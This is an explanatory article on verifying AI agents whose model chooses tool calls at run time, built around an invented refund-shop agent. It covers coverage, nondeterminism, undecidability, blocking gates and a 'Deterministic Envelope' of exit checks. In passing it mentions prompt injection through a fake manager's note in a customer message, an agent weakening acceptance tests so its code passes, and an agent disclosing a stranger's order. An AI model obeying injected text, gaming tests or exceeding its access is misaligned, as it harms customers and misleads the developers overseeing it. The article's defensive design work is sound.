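# Verifying software agents that choose their own next action

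## From written rules to actions chosen at run time

A software agent is a program in which a language model chooses the next action while the program runs. The model takes in text and produces text, some of which requests an action, such as looking up a record, sending a message or paying out money. The program carries out the request, the model reads the result and chooses again, and this repeats until the task ends. Companies use agents to write code, search for information and answer customers.

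Conventional software follows decisions that programmers wrote into its code, and most methods of checking software were developed for such code. Verifying an agent means gathering evidence that it meets its requirements even though nobody fixed the order of its steps in advance.

### One refund task, written twice

Take an invented online shop that wants software to handle its refund requests. The software has six functions to work with:

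- `read_order` fetches the record of an order, with its price and delivery date.
- `draft_reply` saves a message to the customer without sending it.
- `send_reply` sends a message to the customer.
- `change_address` replaces the delivery address on the customer's account.
- `issue_refund` pays a given amount back to the customer.
- `delete_account` removes the customer's account.

The last of these has little to do with refunds, but the shop included it because annoyed customers sometimes ask for both in one message.

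In the conventional version, the customer fills in a web form and picks a reason from a menu. The program then runs these rules:

```
order = read_order(form.order_id)

if days_since(order.delivered) > 30:
    send_reply("Sorry, the refund period has ended.")
else if form.reason == "damaged" or form.reason == "wrong item":
    issue_refund(order.id, order.price)
    send_reply("We have refunded your order.")
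else:
    send_reply("Please send the item back first.")
```

Every request follows one of three paths, and anyone who can read the code can tell which one from the delivery date and the reason.

In the agent version the customer writes in her own words, and the program is a loop:

```
context = [instructions, tool_descriptions, customer_message]

repeat at most 20 times:
    output = model(context)
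    if output contains no tool call:
        stop
    result = run(output.tool, output.arguments)
    context = context + [output, result]
```

The context is everything the model reads. It starts with the shop's instructions in plain English, a description of the six functions (called tools), and the customer's message. The instructions include the rule that refunds are available for thirty days after delivery. On each pass, the model reads the whole context and returns either ordinary text or a tool call, which is a structured request to run a named function with given arguments. If it returns a tool call, the program runs the function, adds the result to the context, and starts another pass.

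Suppose a customer writes that her lamp came with a cracked shade. She opened the parcel only yesterday because a neighbour took it in while she was on holiday. She offers to keep the lamp if the shop refunds half the price, and mentions that she has moved house. The form has no place for most of this, and since the shop delivered the lamp 34 days ago, the written rules send her the first message and stop. The agent might read the order, refund half the price, change the address and send a friendly reply. It might also refuse, or refund the full amount. The sequence of actions and results in one run is called a trajectory, and the same message can lead to a different trajectory on a second run.

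The loop is hardly more complicated in products that people use. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the one in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Codex adds the output of each tool call to the text it sends the model and queries the model again, until the model returns a message for the user instead of another call. A single request could take hundreds of calls, and the text can then outgrow what the model can read at once. When that happens, Codex replaces the history with a shorter version, so the model makes its later choices using a condensed record of the earlier ones.

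### What moved

In the rules version, a programmer wrote the branch condition, `days_since(order.delivered) > 30`, into the source code before any customer arrived, and it always has the same value for a given order on a given day. In the agent version, the thirty-day limit appears only in an English sentence in the instructions. The model computes what to do from that sentence, the order record, the customer's story and whatever else is in the context. The neighbour and the holiday, which no line of code in the rules version reads, can therefore affect the outcome.

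Cao (2026), in *Agentic Software*, puts the contrast formally. A traditional system contains a set *D* of decision rules, which people write in full before the system meets any input. An agent has a model *M* that picks each action from the current state and a memory, and the action produces the next state:

```
a_t = M(s_t, memory)
s_(t+1) = exec(a_t)
```

The rule that decides step *t* therefore need not be written before step *t*. Cao then concludes that the agent itself is the software, and that code becomes something it produces and throws away. That seems too strong for the refund agent, whose loop, twenty-step limit and six functions are ordinary code that programmers wrote in advance. The model now chooses only which function to call, its arguments and when to stop within the limit.

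The developer's own program still runs the functions. As Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains, the model only emits a request, and the program runs the function and returns the result. A handful of tools, such as web search, run on Anthropic's servers instead, where the loop can repeat several times before the developer's program receives anything. All six of the shop's tools run in the shop's own code.

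### Between a fixed workflow and a free agent

The usual terms come from Anthropic's December 2024 guide, *Building effective agents*. It distinguishes workflows, in which models and tools follow "predefined code paths", from agents, in which the model directs its own process and tool use. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (Ge, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 355 papers, still draws on the guide to describe how companies build agents. Simon Willison (2025), a programmer who blogs about language models, recorded a shorter definition from a workshop at Anthropic's developer conference in May 2025: "Agents are models using tools in a loop".

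OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* defines agents as systems that independently accomplish tasks on a user's behalf. It excludes programs that contain a model but do not let it control the execution, such as simple chatbots. The guide uses "workflow" for any sequence of steps that a goal requires, whoever decides on them, so an agent can carry out a workflow. Anthropic instead treats agents and workflows as alternatives. Its usage is more helpful for verification because it distinguishes systems by who fixes the order of the steps.

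Between the two ends lie arrangements that give the model some of the choices:

| Arrangement | What picks the next step | In the refund shop |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed workflow | Code, throughout | The if-then rules |
| Workflow with model steps | Code, though a model does the work inside some steps | Rules decide on the refund, and a model words the reply |
| Graph with some model-chosen transitions | Code at most points, a model at marked ones | A model sorts each message into refund, new address or account closure, and code runs fixed steps for each |
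| Free agent | A model, at every step | The loop |

Hugging Face's *What are agents?*, part of the documentation for an open-source agent library, treats a model's control over a program as a matter of degree and gives a line of code for each stage. If the program only processes the model's text, the model has no influence on the flow. With `if llm_decision()` the model controls one branch, and with `while llm_should_continue()` it controls how long the program runs. Anthropic classifies the single branch, which engineers call routing, as a workflow, even though the model decides the branch condition. This makes sense because programmers still wrote every branch. A graph with three yes-or-no choices in a row has at most eight paths, and someone can draw them all, even if a model makes each choice.

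The distinction between workflows and agents is not always clear. Anthropic also classifies a system as a workflow when one model invents the subtasks and hands them to other models, even though nobody has written the branches. In its Agent Framework documentation, Microsoft avoids the classification problem by asking, for each step, whether the model, the code or a person should decide what happens next. It places most real applications in the middle of the range.

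### Why builders accept less predictability

Microsoft describes the free agent as the most flexible and least predictable arrangement. Builders accept the unpredictability to get the flexibility, mostly where written rules have already worked poorly. OpenAI compares a rules engine for payment fraud to a checklist, which flags a transaction when it meets preset criteria. It compares an agent to an experienced investigator, who may notice something odd about a transaction that breaks no rule. OpenAI recommends agents for decisions that need judgement and have many exceptions, such as refund approval, for rule sets so tangled that every update is costly or risky, and for work that depends on reading free text.

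Hugging Face uses a surfing-trip website to illustrate the limits of prewritten rules. A search bar and a contact form can serve most visitors. But one customer writes that he could come on Monday but has forgotten his passport and may be delayed until Wednesday, and asks whether he can still surf on Tuesday morning, with cancellation insurance. A programmer could write a branch for that message, but the next unusual request would need another branch. An agent with access to weather forecasts, travel distances and staff schedules can work out an answer even if no one foresaw the question.

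Letting a model choose the next action makes software less predictable, and Anthropic warns that it also brings higher costs, slower responses and errors that compound from one step to the next. Hugging Face calls a fully coded workflow "100% reliable" when it fits every query. This is an overstatement, because such a workflow avoids the errors a model would introduce but can still contain programmers' mistakes.

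All four of these companies have a commercial interest in agents, yet each tells builders to prefer a simpler design where one will do. That gives the advice some weight, although it rests more on experience than on measurements. The companies differ somewhat on what counts as simpler. Anthropic recommends trying a single model call first and adding steps or an agent only if that falls short. Microsoft suggests trying a single agent before building a workflow, on the grounds that an agent is easier to set up and debug, and keeping workflows for processes whose order must be guaranteed. The refund loop is a line shorter than the refund rules, but it leaves far more of the decisions to the model.

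### Verification, validation and assurance

*Verification (glossary)*, in the systems engineering reference work SEBoK, gives the standard definition of verification as confirming, through objective evidence, that a system fulfils its specified requirements. If the shop's specification rules out refunds more than thirty days after delivery, a tester can request a refund for an order delivered 31 days ago and check that no money is refunded.

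Validation checks whether the product serves its purpose. *Chapter 10* of SWEBOK, a guide to software engineering, describes verification as building the product correctly and validation as building the right product. The refund rules could pass every test of the thirty-day limit and still fail validation if the shop mainly wanted to keep its customers and the limit drives away those whose neighbours took in the parcel.

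Assurance is a broader term. ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2025), an international vocabulary standard, defines it as "grounds for justified confidence" that a claim has been or will be achieved. Here, a claim is a true-or-false statement about a property, and it can include limits on the uncertainty, the period and the conditions. For example, a developer might claim that over the next year, the software will refund more than the customer paid in fewer than one in 100,000 cases involving domestic orders. Test results, inspections, simulations and audits can all support such a claim. An assurance case sets out the claim, the evidence and the argument connecting them in a form that others can examine.

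### What conventional assurance relies on

Verification starts with written requirements, because nobody can check a program against an unwritten intention. For the refund rules, one requirement would state the thirty-day limit and another would list the reasons that earn an immediate refund. In the research on agents that Ge and colleagues reviewed, requirements received the smallest share of contributions of any stage, and testing received the largest.

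Developers then trace each requirement to the code that implements it, and each piece of code back to a requirement. In the shop's program, the thirty-day limit traces to the first `if`. Under DO-178C, the guidance for software on board aircraft, all source code must trace to requirements, according to Rapita Systems, which sells testing tools. Tests must trace both to requirements and to the structure of the code. Code that traces to no requirement is either unnecessary or a sign that somebody left a requirement out.

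Coverage measures how much of the code the tests have exercised. Branch coverage measures whether they have sent the program each way at every decision. For the refund rules, three tests are enough: a late order, a damaged item reported in time, and an order in time with some other reason. According to Rapita Systems' *DO-178C Guidance*, aircraft software needs more thorough coverage when the consequences of failure are worse. Software with no effect on safety needs no coverage. At higher levels the tests must run every statement, then take every decision both ways. At the highest level they must also show that each condition inside a decision can change the outcome by itself. This is called modified condition/decision coverage. For the refund rules, it would take a fourth test, of a wrong item reported in time, because the second decision contains two conditions joined by "or". NASA asks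 for the same standard in safety-critical software, reasoning that with less coverage a critical decision may depend on a set of conditions that nobody tested. Coverage mainly checks the tests. According to *Tool-Supported Structural Coverage Analysis for DO-178C Compliant Software* (2015), it either shows that the tests derived from the requirements are adequate or provides data for improving them.

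The tests need to be repeatable. A test fixes an input and an expected result, and a correct program should produce that result every time the test runs. This takes some care even with simple rules. `days_since` depends on the date, so the tester has to set the program's clock to a fixed day. Then, if a test that used to pass fails, the developer can look for the cause in whatever changed.

Reviewing changes keeps the other evidence current. NASA's software handbook lists managing changes to requirements, evaluating changes and updating test plans alongside traceability and testing. If the shop extends its refund period from 30 to 60 days, only one line changes, and a colleague can read the edit before it takes effect. The trace links that line to the requirement, which somebody has to amend, and to the test for an order delivered 31 days ago, whose expected result is now wrong.

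## Which verification methods weaken and which still hold

In the agent version, developers extend the refund period from 30 to 60 days by changing one number in an English sentence. A colleague can still review the edit but can't tell from it which refund decisions will change. The other conventional methods weaken in similar ways when developers apply them to the model's choices, but they work as well as before on the ordinary code around the model.

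### The conventional methods, one by one

Branch coverage measures only the decisions that appear as branches in a program's code. The refund agent's loop has one `if`, and a single run that calls a tool and then answers in plain text takes both branches. A second run that reaches the twenty-step limit covers the loop's other exit. Those two tests satisfy even the strictest aviation standard for the loop, because its decision contains only one condition. But six tools and up to twenty calls allow about 4.4 quadrillion sequences of tool names, even ignoring their arguments. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026) point out in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* that statement and branch coverage miss the paths by which an agent selects its tools, and that no widely accepted measure has replaced them.

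Coverage still measures how well tests exercise the harness, the code around the model. Xiong, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests*, measured it for ten widely used open-source agents. They looked especially at harness code that depends on the model's output, such as the code that reads a tool call and runs the tool. On average, the developers' tests covered 44% of the lines and 41% of the branches in that code, and caught 34% of the artificial faults the researchers planted there. Xiong and colleagues conclude that developers neglect this code in particular, but the averages for the whole projects were 49% of lines and 37% of branches, so the neglect looks more general. Coverage of the model-dependent lines also varied widely, from 5% in one agent to 93% in another. Ordinary testing evidently still finds many bugs in harness code, since a test generator the researchers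 built found 122, 88 of them previously unknown.

Tracing assumes that some piece of code implements each requirement. The thirty-day limit now traces to a sentence in the instructions, which the model may not apply. Developers can still link the requirement to tests of the agent's behaviour. Tracing from code back to requirements weakens more, because an agent can start promising vouchers in its replies without any new line of code for a reviewer to question. Some requirements are also hard to state exactly. Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Component Testing*, a review of 262 papers, give "escalate appropriately" as an example of a goal that is partial and depends on context.

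Unit tests check one component at a time against expected results. They still suit `read_order` and `issue_refund`, and *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (2026) recommends them for every agent component with deterministic behaviour, including tools and memory. The model's choices are harder to test because the expected result is hard to write down. A half refund for the cracked lamp might be acceptable, and so might a polite refusal that cites the thirty-day limit. Huo and colleagues describe correctness for agents as a range of acceptable outcomes, which a test must accept while still catching real failures. Even when every component passes, the agent can call working tools in the wrong order, for instance by telling the customer that her refund is on its way before calling `issue_refund`, which then rejects it.

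Regression testing reruns old tests after a change, on the assumption that any new failure comes from the change. But an agent can fail a test it passed an hour ago even though nobody has changed anything. It can also pass after it has become worse. Suppose the agent handles the lamp message acceptably in 95% of runs, and an edit to the instructions lowers this to 80%. One run before the edit and one after will probably both pass. *AgentAssay* (2026) therefore replaces the pass-or-fail verdict with a statistical one based on repeated runs. Conventional regression tests still dominate agent testing, however, according to *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps* (2026).

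Developers normally reproduce a fault by repeating the input. But if an agent issues a wrong refund, a developer may resend the customer's message twenty times and never see the error again. She needs a log of the original run that contains more than the final reply. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) lists the context the model received, its output, each tool call and result, any retries, and each change to the program's state. With this log, she can feed the recorded model outputs back through the agent's loop, which reproduces faults in the code exactly. She can also give the model the recorded context many times to estimate how often it makes the same bad choice, though this may never show why it does.

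Impact analysis identifies what a change could affect, so that developers retest only those parts. In the rules program, they can find those parts by tracing from the edited line. In the agent, the model reads the whole context at every step, so rewording the description of `change_address` could in principle alter how it handles refunds. *Evaluating More with Less* (2026) treats a change to the model, the instructions, the surrounding code, the tools or the environment as a reason to test again. To reduce the amount of testing, the paper compares fourteen strategies for choosing a subset of tests without running the agent. Such a subset can give a quick estimate of how well the changed agent performs, but it does not establish that the omitted behaviour stayed the same. Change control still works, and Mirto and colleagues extend it to model versions and tool descriptions, which a shop can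 record and review like source code.

### Why the same request can lead to different runs

Several of these difficulties come from unpredictability, which has at least five separate causes.

| Cause | Example in the refund shop | What can remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | A random draw selects a refund in one run and a refusal in the next | Always taking the highest-scoring output, or repeating the same random numbers |
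| Arithmetic and batching | A near-tie between two words goes the other way when the server is busy | Software that computes identical scores under any load |
| Changing tool results | `read_order` shows a delivery 29 days ago on Monday and 31 days ago on Wednesday | Recorded results, but only in tests |
| Instructions hidden in data | A customer's message contains a fake note from the manager approving a full refund | No setting of the model |
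| Model updates | The provider replaces the model overnight | Fixing the version, while the provider still offers it |

Sampling is the easiest to explain. A model writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each possible next token *i* it computes a score *z_i*, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities:

```
p_i = exp(z_i / T) / sum over j of exp(z_j / T)
```

*T* is the temperature, a setting that controls how often the model chooses less likely tokens. Hydari and Iqbal describe a support agent with four possible next actions, each simplified to a single token: look up the order, escalate the case, ask for clarification, or deny the request. With scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0 and a temperature of 1, their probabilities are about 64%, 20%, 14% and 2%. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of looking up the order rises to 87%. The formula is undefined at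 zero, so software that offers "temperature 0" usually takes the token with the highest score, and this agent would then always look up the order.

In practice, outputs vary even at temperature 0, because the scores can shift. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition matters. For example, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, while doing the subtraction first gives 0.1. Servers process several users' requests in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order of the additions. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports a test in which a model answered the same prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 and produced 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". When the arithmetic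 was rewritten so that batch size no longer affected the result, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test, the rewritten version took 42 seconds for a job that normally took 26.

Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, measured how much results vary between identical runs. They ran five models ten times on eight sets of multiple-choice questions, with the temperature at 0 and the random seed fixed. Accuracy varied by up to 15% between runs of the same test. The gap between a model's score if one correct run in ten was enough for each question and its score if all ten had to be correct reached about 70%. One small model gave identical results when they ran it on their own machines without the usual speed optimisations. The effect persists in newer models. *The Great Pretender* (2026) reports that at temperature 0, repeated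 answers matched exactly 98.5% of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5 and only 58.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

A company that runs its own model can now remove this variation, with some care. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, tested the "deterministic" modes of two common programs for serving models, each in two configurations. Three of the four configurations gave identical scores in every comparison with one model, but all four showed mismatches with another. The researchers then built a server with a formal proof that load and batching don't change the scores, and its scores matched in all 5,488 comparisons. They add that a deterministic server can still compute the same wrong scores every time.

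Suppose the shop uses such a server at temperature 0. The same context always produces the same output, which makes faults easier to reproduce. But the contexts keep changing as orders age, parcels arrive and payments fail. *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* (2026) describes how small differences in tool results can lead an agent to take different actions even when it picks its tokens deterministically. Customers also phrase the same complaint in different ways, and any of the wording can affect the agent's choice, so passing a test on one message does little to show that the agent will handle the next one correctly. If the fake manager's note misleads the model once, it will do so in every run with the same context. A new model version can also change the response to any of these inputs.

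### How far runs diverge

In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) isolated the variation between runs that comes from the model by using ten simulated tools that always returned the same result for the same arguments. He ran each of six models ten times on each of 19 office tasks, such as finding an email and scheduling a meeting with its sender, for 1,140 runs in total. The temperature was 1, the default for most providers.

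Yagubyan compared two runs by counting the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence of tool names into the other. He divided that count by the length of the longer sequence and subtracted the result from 1. If one run of the refund agent reads the order, refunds and replies, and another also changes the address, the similarity is 1 − 1/4, or 0.75. To compare arguments, he divided the number of settings the two runs shared at a step by the number of distinct settings in either. Two calls that refund $20 and $40 on the same order share one setting out of three, which gives 0.33.

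The average similarity was 0.87 for tool sequences and 0.69 for arguments. Ten runs of a task produced an average of 1.6 to 3.3 different sequences, depending on the model. This is close to the 2.0 to 4.2 that Yagubyan cites from *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026), which studied agents that search for answers to questions. When two runs diverged, 60% of the time they did so within the first two steps. Argument similarity was 0.72 on clearer tasks but only 0.52 on vague ones like "Help me prepare for my meetings tomorrow".

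The final replies matched word for word less than 5% of the time, but this matters less than whether the work was correct, especially if the replies mean the same thing. Yagubyan scored 77.1% of all runs as correct. Failure and varying tool sequences tended to go together: 90.2% of runs were correct where a model used similar tool sequences across its ten runs of a task, against 61.2% where the sequences varied more. These averages don't show how often a second attempt would have changed the outcome, because they combine tasks that a model always failed with tasks that it sometimes failed.

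Differences in arguments did not predict failure, and Yagubyan calls them benign. That may be true of his tasks, where many arguments were search phrases or the wording of a message, but assuming it for `issue_refund` would be risky because its second argument is an amount of money. The six models he tested, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, are well behind current ones, and he ran them at only one temperature. His results are therefore better evidence that divergence happens than of how much to expect from a new agent.

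### What undecidability rules out

Repeated runs can show that an agent usually behaves well, but there is a mathematical argument that no general method can prove that an agent always will.

Jilk (2016), in *Limits to Verification and Validation of Agentic Behavior*, models an agent as a function that takes the history of its inputs and actions and returns the next action. A standard of behaviour is a set of acceptable histories. An agent meets the standard if, starting from any acceptable history, its next action always keeps the history acceptable. Jilk assumes that the standard rules something out and that an acceptable action is always available, so some agents meet the standard and others don't. By Rice's theorem (1953), no procedure can decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. So no procedure can decide for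 every agent whether it meets the standard.

Shi, Du and colleagues (2025) reach a similar result with a more concrete construction in *SoK*, a survey of agent security. In the refund shop, this would be an agent instructed to simulate some program *M* on a given input and to call `delete_account` only if *M* eventually stops. A verifier that could always tell whether such an agent will try to delete the account could also tell whether any program stops, which no procedure can do in general (the halting problem). Shi and colleagues conclude that static access control is "structurally incapable of governing probabilistic agent behaviors".

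The conclusion goes further than the proof. The theorem concerns a procedure that works for every possible agent, and the shop has only one. Jilk notes that someone might still prove by hand that a particular agent meets a standard, though they would have to redo the proof after each change to the code. The refund agent also makes at most twenty model calls, each with limited input and output. If its tools also return results of limited length, it has a finite number of possible runs, and in principle someone could check them all. In practice, an exhaustive check of this agent is impossible because there are too many runs, not because the problem is undecidable. Hydari and Iqbal calculate that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 9.5 × 10⁹³ different continuations of only twenty tokens.

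More importantly, the shop doesn't need to predict a deletion in order to prevent it. Suppose every tool call has to pass this check before it runs:

```
if call.tool == "delete_account":
    reject(call)
```

The agent in the construction might simulate *M* forever, or it might finish and try to delete the account. The check would reject that call, so the account survives either way and nobody has to know whether *M* stops. Shi and colleagues define a safe agent as one that never generates a forbidden sequence of actions, and they prove that nobody can always establish this in advance. The shop, however, can tolerate forbidden requests as long as they never take effect.

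Jilk had already described such a device, which he calls a "deontological governor". It receives the history and the proposed action, and allows the action only if it conforms to the rules. Developers could verify the governor once and keep it while the agent behind it changes or learns. But this only works if code can always decide whether an action conforms, the governor is the last step before the action takes effect, and the agent cannot tamper with it.

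Shi and colleagues also object to checks that consider the current context. Listing the files in a folder looks harmless, they argue, but may be preparation for deleting them, and a check on the immediate step can't detect this. If deletion is forbidden, however, the check only has to detect the deletion when the agent attempts it. The objection is stronger when each individual call is allowed. Their example is an agent with permission to read email, which it could use to summarise meeting notes or to collect password reset links. In the shop, the agent could read a stranger's order and describe it in a reply to someone else. A check that keeps track of which customer is asking can block the agent from opening the stranger's order, because the record shows who placed it. But comparing recorded data can't establish whether a reply is misleading.

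A blocking check can't make the agent do its job, either. If the agent wrongly refuses a refund for a lamp that arrived broken, it makes no forbidden call for the check to block. The check also uses only the records, so it can't detect whether the customer cracked the lampshade herself.

### Proving what the agent can affect

The shop can put the most important limits into the function that pays the money:

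```
function issue_refund(order_id, amount):
    order = lock_and_read(order_id)
    if amount <= 0: reject
    if days_since(order.delivered) > 30: reject
    if order.refunded + amount > order.price: reject
    order.refunded = order.refunded + amount
    pay(order.customer, amount)
```

The thirty-day limit is back in code, so the conventional methods apply to it again, and none of them requires running the model. The limit can be traced to a line of code, unit tests can check orders delivered 30 and 31 days ago, and branch coverage shows whether the tests have triggered each rejection.

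The function also makes it possible to prove that, in every possible run, the shop never refunds more than an order's price. This is true before the agent starts, when nothing has been refunded. A call to `issue_refund` keeps it true, because the function rejects any amount that would break it. The other five tools don't touch refunds, so the claim holds after any sequence of calls, whatever led the model to make them.

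Mirto and colleagues warn that evidence about components doesn't by itself establish a claim about a whole trajectory. That is right for a claim such as "the agent treats customers fairly", but a limit on refunds does carry over to whole trajectories, because every tool preserves it. The proof depends on conditions that developers can check in ordinary ways. All refunds must go through this function, and the lock must stop two simultaneous calls from spending the same remaining balance. The agent must also be unable to edit prices or delivery dates, because the limit is calculated from them.

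Other parts of the system can be verified the same way. A database constraint can reject any record in which the refunds exceed the price, even if another program submits it. Permissions can deny the agent's account the right to delete customers, and a tester can confirm this by logging in as the agent and trying to delete one. A gate, which checks each proposed call before it runs, is also ordinary code as long as its rules depend only on the call and recorded data.

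In the rules version, the shop could prove which action the program would choose for each request. With the agent, it proves limits on the effects of any choice. Those limits also prevent exceptions, so `issue_refund` now rejects the customer whose lamp arrived 34 days ago, even if the model chooses to refund her because of her story about the neighbour. The shop could set the limit in code at 60 days and leave the thirty-day rule in the instructions, with room for exceptions. It could then prove that the agent never refunds an order after day 60, but it could learn how the agent treats customers between day 31 and day 60 only by testing the model.

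## Deciding which steps the model should choose

The refund shop left exceptions between day 31 and day 60 to the model because customers give explanations that a form can't cover in advance. Every refund request requires looking up the order, so the shop has no such reason to leave that step to the model. Developers can decide separately for each step of a task whether to leave it to the model. They can then use conventional methods to verify every step they take away from the model.

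### Four questions about each step

Mandl, Mandl and Häusl (2026), in *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes*, recommend considering ordinary code first, then code that a model writes in advance, and a model at run time only for work that needs interpretation, planning or code generation. With a further question about the model's options, this gives a procedure:

1. Can a programmer write the rule? If so, ordinary code should carry out the step.
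2. If writing the code by hand would be slow, can a model write it once? Developers then validate the code and run it unchanged.
3. Does the step depend on the meaning of something that arrives only at run time, such as a customer's explanation? If so, a model has to choose while the program runs.
4. Which options does the model need for that choice? Picking one of four labels is much easier to check than picking any tool with any arguments.

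In the refund shop, the answers might look like this:

| Step | What decides | Options left to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Fetch the order | Code, before the model runs | None |
| Identify what the customer wants | Model | Refund, new address, account closure, something else |
| Apply the 60-day limit | Code | None |
| Judge a request for a late or partial refund | Model | Nothing, half, the full price, ask a person |
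| Calculate the amount | Code | None |
| Word the reply | Model | Any text |
| Delete the account | The customer, on a web page | None |

The model now picks "half" rather than supplying an amount of money, and code halves the price in the order record, so the model can't refund $400 instead of $40 by adding a zero. It can still pick "half" for a customer who should get a full refund. *From Research Question to Scientific Workflow* (2026) divides the work similarly for scientific computing. Its model produces only a structured description of what the researcher wants, and fixed code builds the workflow from it.

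*LLM-as-Code* (2026) argues in general terms for letting code, rather than the model, set the order of steps. Because a model samples its next step, no improvement in models can guarantee that a loop will visit every item on a list, whereas ordinary code can. But the argument doesn't show how often models get the order wrong, or whether fixing the order produces better results.

### Code that a model writes once

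Suppose the shop uses a dozen couriers, each with its own format for delivery dates. A model can write a converter for each format faster than a programmer could, and testers can check the converters' output against dates they already know. When a customer asks for a refund, the converter can then process the delivery date without running a model.

In *Compiled AI*, Trooskens, Sharma and colleagues (2026) build whole workflows this way. A model writes short functions, typically 20 to 50 lines, inside templates that developers have already tested. The code must pass a security scan, syntax and type checks, a trial run in isolation, and a comparison with known correct outputs. If it fails, the model receives the errors and tries again. Once the code passes, fixed code controls the order of steps, tool choice and error handling.

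The researchers tried this on 400 tasks that required turning a request into the right function call. The model wrote correct code for 384, and comparison with known outputs caught the other 16 before deployment. Writing the code took 9,600 tokens, while having a model handle a request directly took 552 each time, so the code saved tokens after about 17 requests (9,600 / 552). Validation caught every failure because the benchmark supplied the right answers, and a team with only a few worked examples would probably miss some. Even so, any remaining error is an ordinary programming error that someone can find and fix, as *Metadata-Driven AI* (2026) points out about its own, independently developed version of the method.

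A second test, on 5,680 scanned invoices, shows where this approach stops working. Code that relied on text patterns alone extracted 20.3% of the key fields correctly. Code that ran the same steps every time but called a model to read the fields got 80.0%, the same as a model handling each invoice directly. The task needed a model to read the invoices, but not to choose the order of the steps. Trooskens and colleagues, most of whom work for the company XY.AI Labs, therefore recommend agents only for tasks whose steps nobody can specify in advance.

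Trooskens and colleagues' medical example gives the model an equally small role. An insurer must decide whether to pay for a drug that treats diabetes and obesity. The model reads the patient's notes and fills in four fields: whether she has type 2 diabetes, her blood sugar level, her body mass index (BMI), and whether earlier treatments failed. Code sends implausible blood sugar values to a person. It then approves the drug if the patient has diabetes, or if her BMI is at least 30 and earlier treatments failed. Anyone can read and test that rule. But if the model enters a BMI of 31 when the notes list 29, the value has the right format and looks plausible, so the code may approve a claim it should deny. They acknowledge that checking the format can't catch such errors.

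### The Deterministic Envelope

Some tasks need more freedom than a single field or label. A coding agent, for instance, has to explore a program before it knows which files to change. For such tasks Mandl and colleagues propose the Deterministic Envelope, which lets the model work freely but checks the result before anything else depends on it. It has four parts:

1. **Accepted input state.** The run starts from something that people or earlier checks have approved, such as a particular version of a program and its requirements. Before the run, developers list the properties of the result that matter, fix the conditions it must meet, and record the prompt, model version and settings.
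2. **Free variation.** The model can call tools, write drafts and abandon them, in a different order each time. Everything it produces is provisional.
3. **Exit check.** The check compares the listed properties with the conditions, which nobody may change during the run.
4. **Accepted output state.** A result that passes becomes official and can serve as the input to another envelope. If a result fails, the previous accepted state remains in force.

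In symbols, let *y* be a result, *π(y)* the properties of it that matter, and *C* the conditions:

```
accept y             if π(y) satisfies C
y and y' equivalent  if π(y) = π(y')
```

Two acceptable results need not be equivalent. If the only condition is that a refund must not exceed the price, a half refund and a full refund both pass, and another run may produce either. The envelope limits which results can take effect but does not make them repeatable.

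Letting the model choose the steps also works only if none of those steps is irreversible. The refund agent can call `read_order` and `draft_reply` any number of times, but `issue_refund` and `send_reply` must wait until after the exit check. Otherwise, the check might reject a refund that the customer has already received.

#### Checking bank account numbers

Mandl and colleagues illustrate the envelope with a coding agent that adds a check on IBANs, the international format for bank account numbers, to a payment service. The requirement is that the service must reject an invalid IBAN with error code 422. The agent's changes have to meet seven conditions:

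- The acceptance tests for the requirement pass, so the service rejects the invalid IBANs in them with code 422.
- All the existing regression tests pass.
- The changes add no outside software that is missing from an approved list.
- The interface that other programs use stays the same.
- An automatic scan of the code finds no new security problem of medium or higher severity.
- The agent has changed files only in the payments folder.
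- The acceptance tests themselves are unchanged.

The last condition prevents the agent from passing by weakening the tests, which it also lacks permission to edit. A company's development process may already include most of the other conditions, so only the tests for the new requirement need extra work.

In the first of three imagined runs, the agent writes the check itself and meets all seven conditions. In the second, it uses an outside library that isn't on the approved list, so the exit check rejects the change even if the library works perfectly. In the third, it again writes the check itself, organises the code differently, and passes. The first and third results have the same listed properties, so they count as equivalent under the envelope.

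However, neither the requirement nor the tests specify how to handle a lowercase IBAN. One version of the code might accept it and another reject it, and both would pass. If the difference matters, somebody has to notice it, amend the requirement and add a test for later changes. The exit check can't reveal a property that nobody thought to list, and Mandl and colleagues offer no general method for finding the right properties.

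The finished IBAN check is ordinary code. The agent chose its own steps while writing it, but no model runs when a customer later enters an account number.

#### How wide to make the envelope

How much freedom a model should have depends, in this scheme, on how easily someone can check the result and whether its effects can be reversed:

| | Easy to check | Hard to check |
|---|---|---|
| **Reversible** | Wide envelope, with automatic acceptance | Acceptance, with review of a sample or review afterwards |
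| **Irreversible** | Narrow envelope, with a strict check before the effect | Human approval, or no model at run time |

A saved draft is reversible, though code can't easily judge whether it is fair to the customer. A refund is hard to recover, but code can compare the amount with the price before the money is sent. Deleting an account belongs in the bottom right cell because it is hard to reverse and code can't tell whether an angry customer who asked for it meant it. The table covers how freely a model may work towards a result, while risk tiers classify the individual calls.

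Mandl and colleagues have not tested the envelope, the table or their guidelines empirically. The IBAN runs are thought experiments, and the evidence on constraining models comes from studies of narrower techniques.

### What constraints have achieved in tests

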